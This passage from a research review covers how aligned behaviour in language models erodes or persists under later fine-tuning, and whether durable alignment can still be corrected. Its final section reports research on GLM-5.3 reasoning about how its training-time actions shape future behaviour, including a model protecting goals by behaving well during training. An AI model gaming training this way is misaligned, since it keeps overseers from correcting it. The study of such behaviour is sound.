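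The further training was harmless, but it was probably a harder test than most because training on the Qwen model's own answers, as with replay afterwards, pulls the weights towards the model as it was before alignment. Training on a company's own documents would push the weights in some other direction, which might affect the behaviour less or more.

LoRA and full fine-tuning produced behaviours that lasted about equally long under the same further training. This would be more evidence against the trade only if LoRA had forgotten less than full fine-tuning. LoRA often does forget less, but in this set-up GPQA fell to 48% with LoRA and to about 51% with full fine-tuning.

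The method of *later* training mattered too. Continuing to train the same LoRA weights eroded the behaviour more than merging them into the model and starting a new set, or than updating every weight at a low learning rate. The behaviour also seemed to last longer with mixed replay than with SFT on Claude's responses alone, by an amount that depended on the replayed prompts. De la Fuente and Conmy call these comparisons suggestive, since most rest on one run. In one case, a gap of 8 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when they tested both in the same session.

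### Early exposure

Midtraining both adds new documents and changes the timing, so either could explain its advantage. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of timing. The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on texts about music until the models stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. In some runs, they mixed part of the music data into pretraining. They repeated the experiment with instruction data in place of music or chemistry, and with models of 1 billion parameters.

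After post-training, the models predicted held-out music text about equally well, regardless of how much music they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry stage, the more music a model had seen in pretraining, the better it still predicted music text. A test at the end of post-training would not have revealed this difference, and researchers have tested nearly all methods for reducing the alignment tax only at that point.

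Early exposure gave those models more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second version in which every model saw each music text exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. Moving more of the data into pretraining lowered the score after post-training but raised the score after later training on chemistry. They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, although they also describe the score after chemistry as improving consistently as the early share grows. The best split presumably depends on how much a developer values performance at release relative to performance after further training.

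In all four combinations of datasets, early exposure improved the trade-off between retaining music and learning chemistry, and between retaining music and retaining general web text. Using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, in post-training improved durability further. Mixing 1% of web text into post-training also helped, though in the larger model this mainly protected general performance.

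Their explanation uses a simple network with two layers, in which the strength of each feature is a product $w=ab$ of one weight from each layer. If the data call for a strength of $s$, gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta a\propto b\,(s-ab),\qquad \Delta b\propto a\,(s-ab).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, neither can change. A feature that only music uses does not develop during training on general text, and post-training on music then cannot start it. The model has to fit the music by changing features that it shares with other subjects. This immediately harms its general ability, and later chemistry training changes the same features again. A little music in pretraining is enough to start the music feature, provided it matters enough for music, and chemistry training then does not change it.

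If real models work like this, reusing shared features causes both the alignment tax and poor durability, and a method that avoids this reuse would reduce both. But the theorem relies on the convenient assumptions that training on chemistry never changes the specialized features and that a feature starting at zero stays at zero. In a real network, most weights are small but not zero. Feng and colleagues also measured how well small models predict text, rather than what values they hold, and did not test preference tuning.

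### Do values last longer than refusals?

Researchers have begun to test early training on values as well. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an attempt to put values into a model before fine-tuning. It gives a common reason for doing so, citing the work on elasticity by Ji and colleagues as evidence that later fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviours but not pretrained ones.

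The results so far are mixed. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), some models learned a set of values from the first token of pretraining. After post-training, the researchers trained these and other models on 60,000 examples from chemistry education. Every model's scores on two tests of values fell, but the models that had learned the values earliest still scored highest. They had also scored highest before the chemistry training, so their lead is weaker evidence that early training lasts than a slower decline would be.

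Early training did not clearly protect refusals. Harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry stage and 20–60% of the time afterwards, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data, about 5% of the total, kept the rate at about 2% and mostly restored the value scores. This only helps if whoever does the later training has the safety examples and chooses to use them.

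*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models stayed roughly as aligned during further capabilities fine-tuning as they had been at the end of post-training, with no sign of elasticity. This held regardless of what the models had read in pretraining, so the fine-tuning may have been too mild, or too unrelated to the behaviour, to show whether early training protects alignment.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports less encouraging results for midtraining, finding that compassion acquired at that stage degrades under ordinary post-training by an amount that depends on the domain. It also describes an earlier comparison in which fine-tuning on code reduced safety less than fine-tuning on general chat or on helpful answers, apparently because code prompts have little in common with alignment data. Harmless data such as chemistry texts, general chat and code evidently differ in how much they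 weaken a given behaviour.

### When the later training teaches another preference

Developers often tune a model on one preference after another, and the later tuning can erode behaviour learned earlier. Bhandari and colleagues ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four such settings, training on the preferences in both orders. The settings other than their test of helpfulness and harmlessness on one dataset show how uneven the effect is. The scores are again percentages of preference pairs, where 50% means no change from the original model. The last column gives the size of the second weight change relative to the first.

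| First preference, then second | Score on the first: before → after the second | Further weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1 → 80.1 | 4.5% |
| Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0 → 57.0 | 5.1% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6 → 95.9 | 9.3% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3 → 57.4 | 9.1% |
| Instruction following, then honesty | 85.1 → 87.8 | 16.1% |
| Honesty, then instruction following | 82.4 → 84.1 | 16.0% |

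The weights moved furthest in the last two rows, where the first preference became stronger, and least in the first two, where it became weaker. The distance they moved was therefore a poor predictor of how much the first preference eroded in these settings. The compatibility of the two preferences seems to have mattered much more. Training on instruction following alone had already brought the honesty score to 84%, so the two stages partly trained the same behaviour.

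How well the model had learned the first preference may also matter. Preferences that scored 66–67% after their own stage all declined later, by 6 to 11 points if one includes the earlier dataset. Of the four that scored above 80%, only verbosity declined. This fits poorly with the idea that more thorough alignment rebounds faster. However, there are only eight comparisons, and the strongest preferences were often also the compatible ones.

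Bhandari and colleagues also found that when harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on the earlier dataset, the margin improved on 39% of the helpfulness pairs and shrank on the rest. It shrank most on the pairs where the model's preference had been clearest, so a strong preference evidently did not protect a pair by itself. In the runs with honesty and instruction following, the pairs with the clearest preferences gained the most.

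### A pull back, and a trace that remains

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang and colleagues offer a theory of erosion under SFT. Let $S$ be the probability that a model behaves in the aligned way. In the simplest case, where a response is a single token and training on one token affects no others directly, one small training step changes $S$ by

$$\Delta S=\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i\;-\;S\sum_i a_i^2\;+\;(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\Big].$$

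Here $\eta$ is the step size and $p_i$ is the frequency of response $i$ in the new training data. The model gives response $i$ probability $a_i$ when it behaves in the aligned way and $b_i$ when it doesn't. The first sum is the "driving force", which raises $S$ if the new data resemble the model's aligned responses more than its other ones. The remaining terms are the "rebound force". They arise because each step moves probability from the model's current responses to the training text.

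The sum $\sum_i a_i^2$ is largest when the aligned behaviour is narrow. Suppose $S=0.9$, the new data favour neither kind of response, and the unaligned responses are spread evenly over ten options. The rebound is $-0.9\times1+0.1\times0.1=-0.89$ if the model always refuses with the same phrase, and $-0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.1=-0.08$ if it has ten equally likely refusals, so the narrow behaviour erodes about eleven times as fast.

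Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of refusals. The first set used a single fixed sentence, the second used ten sentences, the third had natural refusals written by a Qwen model, and the fourth had those natural refusals rewritten in ten styles. They then trained the models on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. When compared at the same level of safety, models trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster. More varied refusals had also made the models safer before the Alpaca training.

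This suggests another explanation for Ji and colleagues' finding that models trained on more examples of a behaviour lost it faster. More examples of the same kind could have made the behaviour narrower and therefore easier to lose. The formula also doesn't fully support the claim that strong alignment is the most unstable. The rebound grows with $S$, but it is multiplied by $S(1-S)$, which shrinks towards zero as $S$ approaches 1. With a stock refusal and neutral data, erosion is fastest when $S$ is about two thirds and very slow at 0.99.

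Elasticity and this theory both predict that a behaviour tends to fade, but they differ on what remains. If the model were simply returning to its pretrained state, its earlier training should have no effect once its behaviour was back where it began. Huang and colleagues tested this by training models on positive film reviews for up to 1,024 steps, then on negative ones until the share of positive text they wrote was within half a percentage point of its starting level. When training on positive reviews resumed, the models that had spent longer on them the first time learned faster.

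The trace also appeared in the model's probabilities. Gemma-2-2B originally gave the positive reviews an average log-probability of −3.000 per token. After 128 steps of training on positive reviews and then training on negative ones, the average was −2.893. When the positive training lasted 1,024 steps, it was −2.874, which makes each token about 13% more likely than at the start. A test of behaviour would have found no difference between these models and the original.

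Some of this trace may come from training on film reviews in general, not from training on positive ones. The negative reviews were also film reviews, so they would have made the wording of positive ones more familiar too. A longer first stage may also have needed a longer second stage to cancel it, so the model would have seen more reviews in total. The study has no control model trained only on negative reviews, which would show how much of the trace to discount. The difference in relearning speed is harder to explain this way, though as with relearning tests of hidden knowledge, it could mean only that the weights had stayed close to values that produce positive text.

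Huang and colleagues regard their findings as compatible with elasticity, which seems right. A model can move back towards its pretrained behaviour and still retain traces of its alignment training. Alignment can therefore change a model's internals more than its durability suggests. These traces don't help people who use the model after the aligned behaviour has faded, but they should let its developer restore that behaviour with less training.

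### Erosion as geometry

A more general account starts from the weights. Suppose later training changes them by $\delta$. If the change is small and the model was at its best on the alignment data, the loss of alignment is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix measured on the alignment data. This is the quantity that EWC approximates, except that alignment now plays the part of the old task. A long move in a harmless direction can therefore do less damage than a short one in a sensitive direction, which is how the weights in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments could move furthest where nothing eroded.

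In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues tested the formula on LLaMA-3-8B across 30 tasks, and it predicted the measured damage almost perfectly (R² = 0.991). They also derive the best performance that later training can reach on the new task while keeping the damage below a set limit. They call the resulting loss of performance on that task the "alignment tax", so in their paper the person who adapts an aligned model bears the tax, rather than the person who aligned it.

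By their account, the damage grows quadratically over a series of adaptations. If each adaptation changes the weights by the same $\delta$, ten of them add up to $10\delta$, and because the formula is quadratic in $\delta$, the damage is 100 times that of one. If the ten changes pointed in unrelated directions, the damage would on average be only 10 times as large.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that damage can grow faster still, with the fourth power of training time. They treat training as a smooth path that starts at the aligned weights $\theta^*$ and runs downhill on the new task's loss. After a short time $t$,

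$$\theta(t)-\theta^*\approx -t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the new loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Suppose $g$ is perpendicular to every direction that matters for alignment, so that the first term does no harm. The second term can still point in a sensitive direction, because the slope changes as the weights move and the path bends. The harmful part of the movement then grows as $t^2$, and the damage as its square. Their theorems give a lower limit of roughly

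$$\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the path bends towards sensitive directions. Doubling the length of training multiplies this limit by 16, which could make a smooth decline look like a sudden collapse.

Springer and colleagues' conclusion that erosion is structurally inevitable holds only under their assumptions. The aligned model must match the ideal behaviour perfectly, although they say that weaker conditions would do. Alignment must depend on a few sharply curved directions, the first gradient must have almost no component along them, and the path must then bend towards them by at least $\gamma$. The last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The law also covers only the early part of training, and they found that calculating $\gamma$ would take too much compute, so nobody has tested the fourth power itself.

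Their experiments support some of this picture. In the models they examined, a few directions accounted for most of the curvature. They calculated $\delta^{\top}F\delta$, without the factor of one half, for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B after full fine-tuning on seven datasets. With one exception, this quantity separated the datasets that damaged safety most from the ordinary ones. With LoRA there was no clear relation, possibly because of the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found. The calculation needs the finished weight change, so it can warn of damage before safety testing but only after training.

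Erosion under harmless training is common, but whether it happens depends on the model and the training method. In their experiments, full fine-tuning on 100 school maths problems raised Qwen's average harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. The same problems raised Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38, and with LoRA Llama's stayed at 1.10.

### Where a trade could come from

The same formula helps to show when retention and durability would conflict. Let $\delta_1$ be the change in the weights during alignment training and $\delta_2$ the change during later training. The ability lost in the first stage and the alignment lost in the second are approximately

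$$\tfrac12\,\delta_1^{\top}F_{\text{general}}\,\delta_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12\,\delta_2^{\top}F_{\text{aligned}}\,\delta_2 .$$

The two expressions have no term in common, so nothing prevents both from being small.

Any alignment method that limits forgetting by keeping the weights close to where they started can also make the new behaviour easier for later training to remove. If a tiny change in the weights was enough to produce a behaviour, the behaviour must be very sensitive to movement in that direction, and an equally tiny change back would remove it. Suppose alignment training moved the weights by 0.1 in a certain direction. Later training that moves them back by 0.1 would undo the whole change, but if alignment training had moved them by 1, the same step would undo only a tenth of it. This is the best argument for a trade-off between preserving earlier abilities and making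 new behaviours last.

The argument holds only if later training moves the model in that particular direction. Training on chemistry texts is unlikely to do so unless the behaviour relies on features that chemistry also uses. Training on answers written by the starting model is very likely to, which may be why it removed so much of the behaviour in Qwen3-32B. The argument would not apply to a method that limits forgetting by giving the behaviour its own features, as early exposure seems to do.

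To settle whether training methods that cause less forgetting also produce more durable behaviours, researchers would have to bring several models to the same level of behaviour using methods that cause different amounts of forgetting, then give them all the same later training. Feng and colleagues came closest, with models that were equally good at music and differed only in when they had been trained on it. The models that kept more of their musical ability through later training on chemistry had also kept more of their general ability. Nobody has yet published an equivalent experiment for RLHF or DPO.

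## Whether durable alignment can still be corrected

Methods that make a behaviour last do so whether or not the behaviour was a good idea. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse certain medical questions and later decides that it should answer them. The method that protected those refusals from erosion could also make them harder to correct.

The case for durability is that training rarely stops at alignment. Companies later teach their models new skills, and other people fine-tune open models, often without any safety data to mix in. But developers also make mistakes and change their aims, which is a reason to keep models correctable. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that OpenAI intends its model specification to apply at most three months ahead, and that Anthropic expects to change its constitution for Claude in important ways. Forethought worries that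 the behaviour of today's models will carry over into later ones anyway.

Durability and correctability conflict less than they seem to, because most training that erodes a behaviour isn't aimed at it, whereas a correction is. Suppose a behaviour depends on a single direction with $F=100$. By the formula for lost alignment, $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$, harmless training that moves the weights a long way overall but only 0.01 in that direction causes a loss of 0.005. A correction that moves them 0.1 in that direction has 100 times the effect. A behaviour can therefore survive harmless training, such as training on chemistry, and still be easy to reverse on purpose. Qi and colleagues' deeper refusals were roughly like this, since they held up better under harmless training but could still be undone by training on harmful examples.

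That example also shows where durability conflicts with correction. Anyone with access to the weights can train the model to change a specific behaviour, so a method that stops an attacker from removing good behaviour may also stop the developer from removing bad behaviour.

### Correcting a known fault

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained faults into GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B and then tried to remove them. One fault was following a hint in the prompt that pointed to the wrong answer on a multiple-choice exam. The original GPT-OSS-20B did this on 26.1% of the questions it answered correctly without the hint, and the faulty version did it on 70.3%. SFT on 1,000 corrected examples reduced the rate to 5.9% and raised accuracy on questions without hints from 45.5% to 57.2%, about where it had been before the fault was trained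 in.

The fault was therefore easy to correct, but the correction partly wore off. After SFT on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the model followed the hint 11.1% of the time. He and colleagues had more success with PEARL, a version of GRPO that starts some responses partway through a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. With PEARL, the rate was 2.0% after the correction and 4.1% after the unrelated training. On Qwen3-4B, the two methods ended up close, at 4.5% for SFT and 4.0% for PEARL.

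A correction made with PEARL also withstood training meant to bring the fault back. In a second experiment, SFT on insecure code had led GPT-OSS-20B to give harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. PEARL reduced the rate to about 1%, and it stayed below 2% after 18,000 further examples of insecure code. When SFT was used for the correction instead, the same examples raised the rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. If PEARL had trained in a mistaken behaviour, the same durability would have made it harder to correct.

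When He and colleagues trained the PEARL-corrected model more directly, on 2,000 examples of following wrong hints, the rate still rose from 2.0% to 21.8%. But they had created the original faults with ordinary SFT, so they did not test how hard it is to remove a fault created by PEARL.

A developer may be able to repair a misaligned model without finding the exact examples that caused the problem. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports that a short round of training on corrected answers repaired a misaligned model better than the same amount of generic training. Corrected answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the medical questions that had caused the misalignment.

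### A falling ability to learn

A correction can also fail because the model has become worse at learning in general, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old abilities, and from resistance to changing one particular behaviour.

The main historical evidence comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained image networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they were learning about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

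Reinforcement learning with PPO had the same problem. A simulated ant learned to walk but adapted less well each time the researchers changed the friction of the floor. Many units in the networks had become inactive, and the weights had grown. Penalizing large weights helped, and so did continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny share of little-used units to random values. Dohare and colleagues did not test language models because a systematic study would have cost too much.

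Researchers could distinguish loss of plasticity from resistance by training both an aligned model and its pre-alignment version on an unrelated skill and on the reverse of the aligned behaviour. If the aligned model learns both more slowly than the earlier version, it has lost plasticity. If it is slower only to reverse the behaviour, it has become resistant, which may be what the developer wanted.

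A method meant to produce resistance might also reduce plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout made loss of plasticity worse, while Feng and colleagues found that dropout during post-training made what a model had learned more durable. The two studies differed too much in their networks and training for this to be more than a hint, but it is a reason to check whether a durable model can still learn other things.

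### Over-trained language models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, found something similar in a language model. They trained EvoLM-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters, with either 2 or 32 passes of SFT on maths, followed by GRPO. The scores below are averages over five maths tests and three tests of other subjects. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a low value means the model is very confident.

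| SFT | Entropy after SFT | Score before GRPO | Score after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 0.184 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 0.024 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then repair | – | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The over-trained model looked slightly better before reinforcement learning but gained only 4.9 points from it, while the other model gained 7.9. SFT had moved the over-trained model's weights much further from the base model, with sharp spikes in a small number of them. During GRPO, its gradients were larger but its weights moved less.

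Overconfidence may explain part of this, because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled answers are equally good. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, so if a model gives the better kind of answer one time in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups will include it. A developer who used reinforcement learning to correct a near-certain refusal would have the same difficulty. Correcting it with SFT should be easier, because the developer supplies the new answers.

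Liu and colleagues repair the over-trained model in two steps. They first average its weights equally with those of the base model, then find the neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions and reset them to their base-model values. (Continual backpropagation does almost the opposite, resetting the units that matter least.) The repaired model gained 12.1 points from GRPO, but this overstates the benefit because the repair had first lowered its score by 4.6 points. Final scores are a fairer comparison, and the repaired model's was half a point higher than the moderately trained model's. Averaging alone reached 17.0, so the reset added little.

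The effect was smaller in Qwen3-8B trained to use tools. Its final average was 53.8 after moderate SFT, 52.5 after too much SFT and 53.9 with the repair.

These experiments measured skills rather than alignment, and 32 passes at a constant learning rate is extreme. The repair could also make an aligned model less safe. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on Llama, weight averaging erased about half or more of the safety gain. A developer who used the repair would probably have to align the model again, although models can relearn an earlier behaviour faster than they first learned it.

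### When the path of training matters

A model shows hysteresis if its final state depends on its training path as well as its final settings. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested for this in DPO by training the base model Mistral-7B with LoRA. One set of runs used $\beta=0.01$ for 200 steps. The other used $\beta=0.02$ for 200 steps and then $\beta=0.01$ for 200 more.

Pollanen scored the models by how much more probability they gave to correct answers than to wrong ones, so a positive score means a model favored the correct answers. On logic questions, the average over five runs was +0.29 for the first path and −0.12 for the second. Scores for following a required format were also lower on the second path, at −1.02 compared with −0.76 on the first. If this is hysteresis, a developer who chose the wrong $\beta$ could not fix the mistake by changing $\beta$ and continuing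 to train. Going back to a copy of the model saved before the mistake would be safer.

However, the second path was twice as long, so the extra training alone could have caused the damage. Pollanen did not run 400 steps at $\beta=0.01$ for comparison, and used only three logic questions and four format questions. Pollanen also describes a higher $\beta$ as stronger alignment pressure, but in DPO a higher $\beta$ usually holds the model closer to the reference model, which makes it harder to say what the first stage did.

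In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely, as the insecure code did to GPT-OSS-20B. They used SFT with LoRA to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the cycle starting with safe advice.

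When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, about 40 examples of safe advice removed most of the misbehaviour, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. A developer would want both results. But when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

The apparent durability was therefore mostly a side effect of the data. The model kept responding each time the data changed, which is mildly reassuring about plasticity, but three rounds of training are very few compared with the thousands of tasks that Dohare and colleagues used.

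### Correction by instruction

Companies that build on someone else's model often try to change its behaviour with written instructions before they try training. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct would change their decisions about removing online posts and health claims when given a new policy. The paper reports that the models often kept their earlier decisions, and that SFT with LoRA on the new policy sometimes increased this "inertia".

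Much of that inertia was correct behaviour. In one test, Llama had allowed 127 posts and then received a stricter policy on hate speech. According to the researchers' labels, the new policy should still allow 99 of those posts, which were neither hateful nor offensive, and remove the other 28. Llama changed 48% of its decisions when the policy was in the prompt, but only 21% after LoRA training. By my calculation from the researchers' percentages, the prompted model correctly removed 24 of the 28 posts but also wrongly removed 37 of the 99 harmless ones. The LoRA-trained model removed 22 of the 28 and only 5 of the 99.

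The models did not fully adjust to a more permissive policy, which allows offensive posts that are not hate speech. The prompted Llama model still removed about a third of the offensive posts it had removed before, and Mistral still removed about 18%.

### Durability through the model's own reasoning

A model might also preserve its behaviour by reasoning about how training will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes this in a model from Z.ai. The researchers, who work at Apollo Research, found the reasoning in transcripts of standard tests without trying to elicit it. GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that a misaligned action could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and took this into account in deciding what to do. In these examples, it seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting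 were the ones its developers intended. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes it calling resistance to shutdown a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". But a model could protect bad goals in the same way, by behaving well during training so that training has nothing to correct. Tests for resistance and loss of plasticity might miss this, because the model's weights could be as plastic as ever. Højmark and Newman do not show that GLM-5.3's reasoning changed the outcome of any training. Their best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, and they urge developers to look for it throughout training as well as in the finished model.
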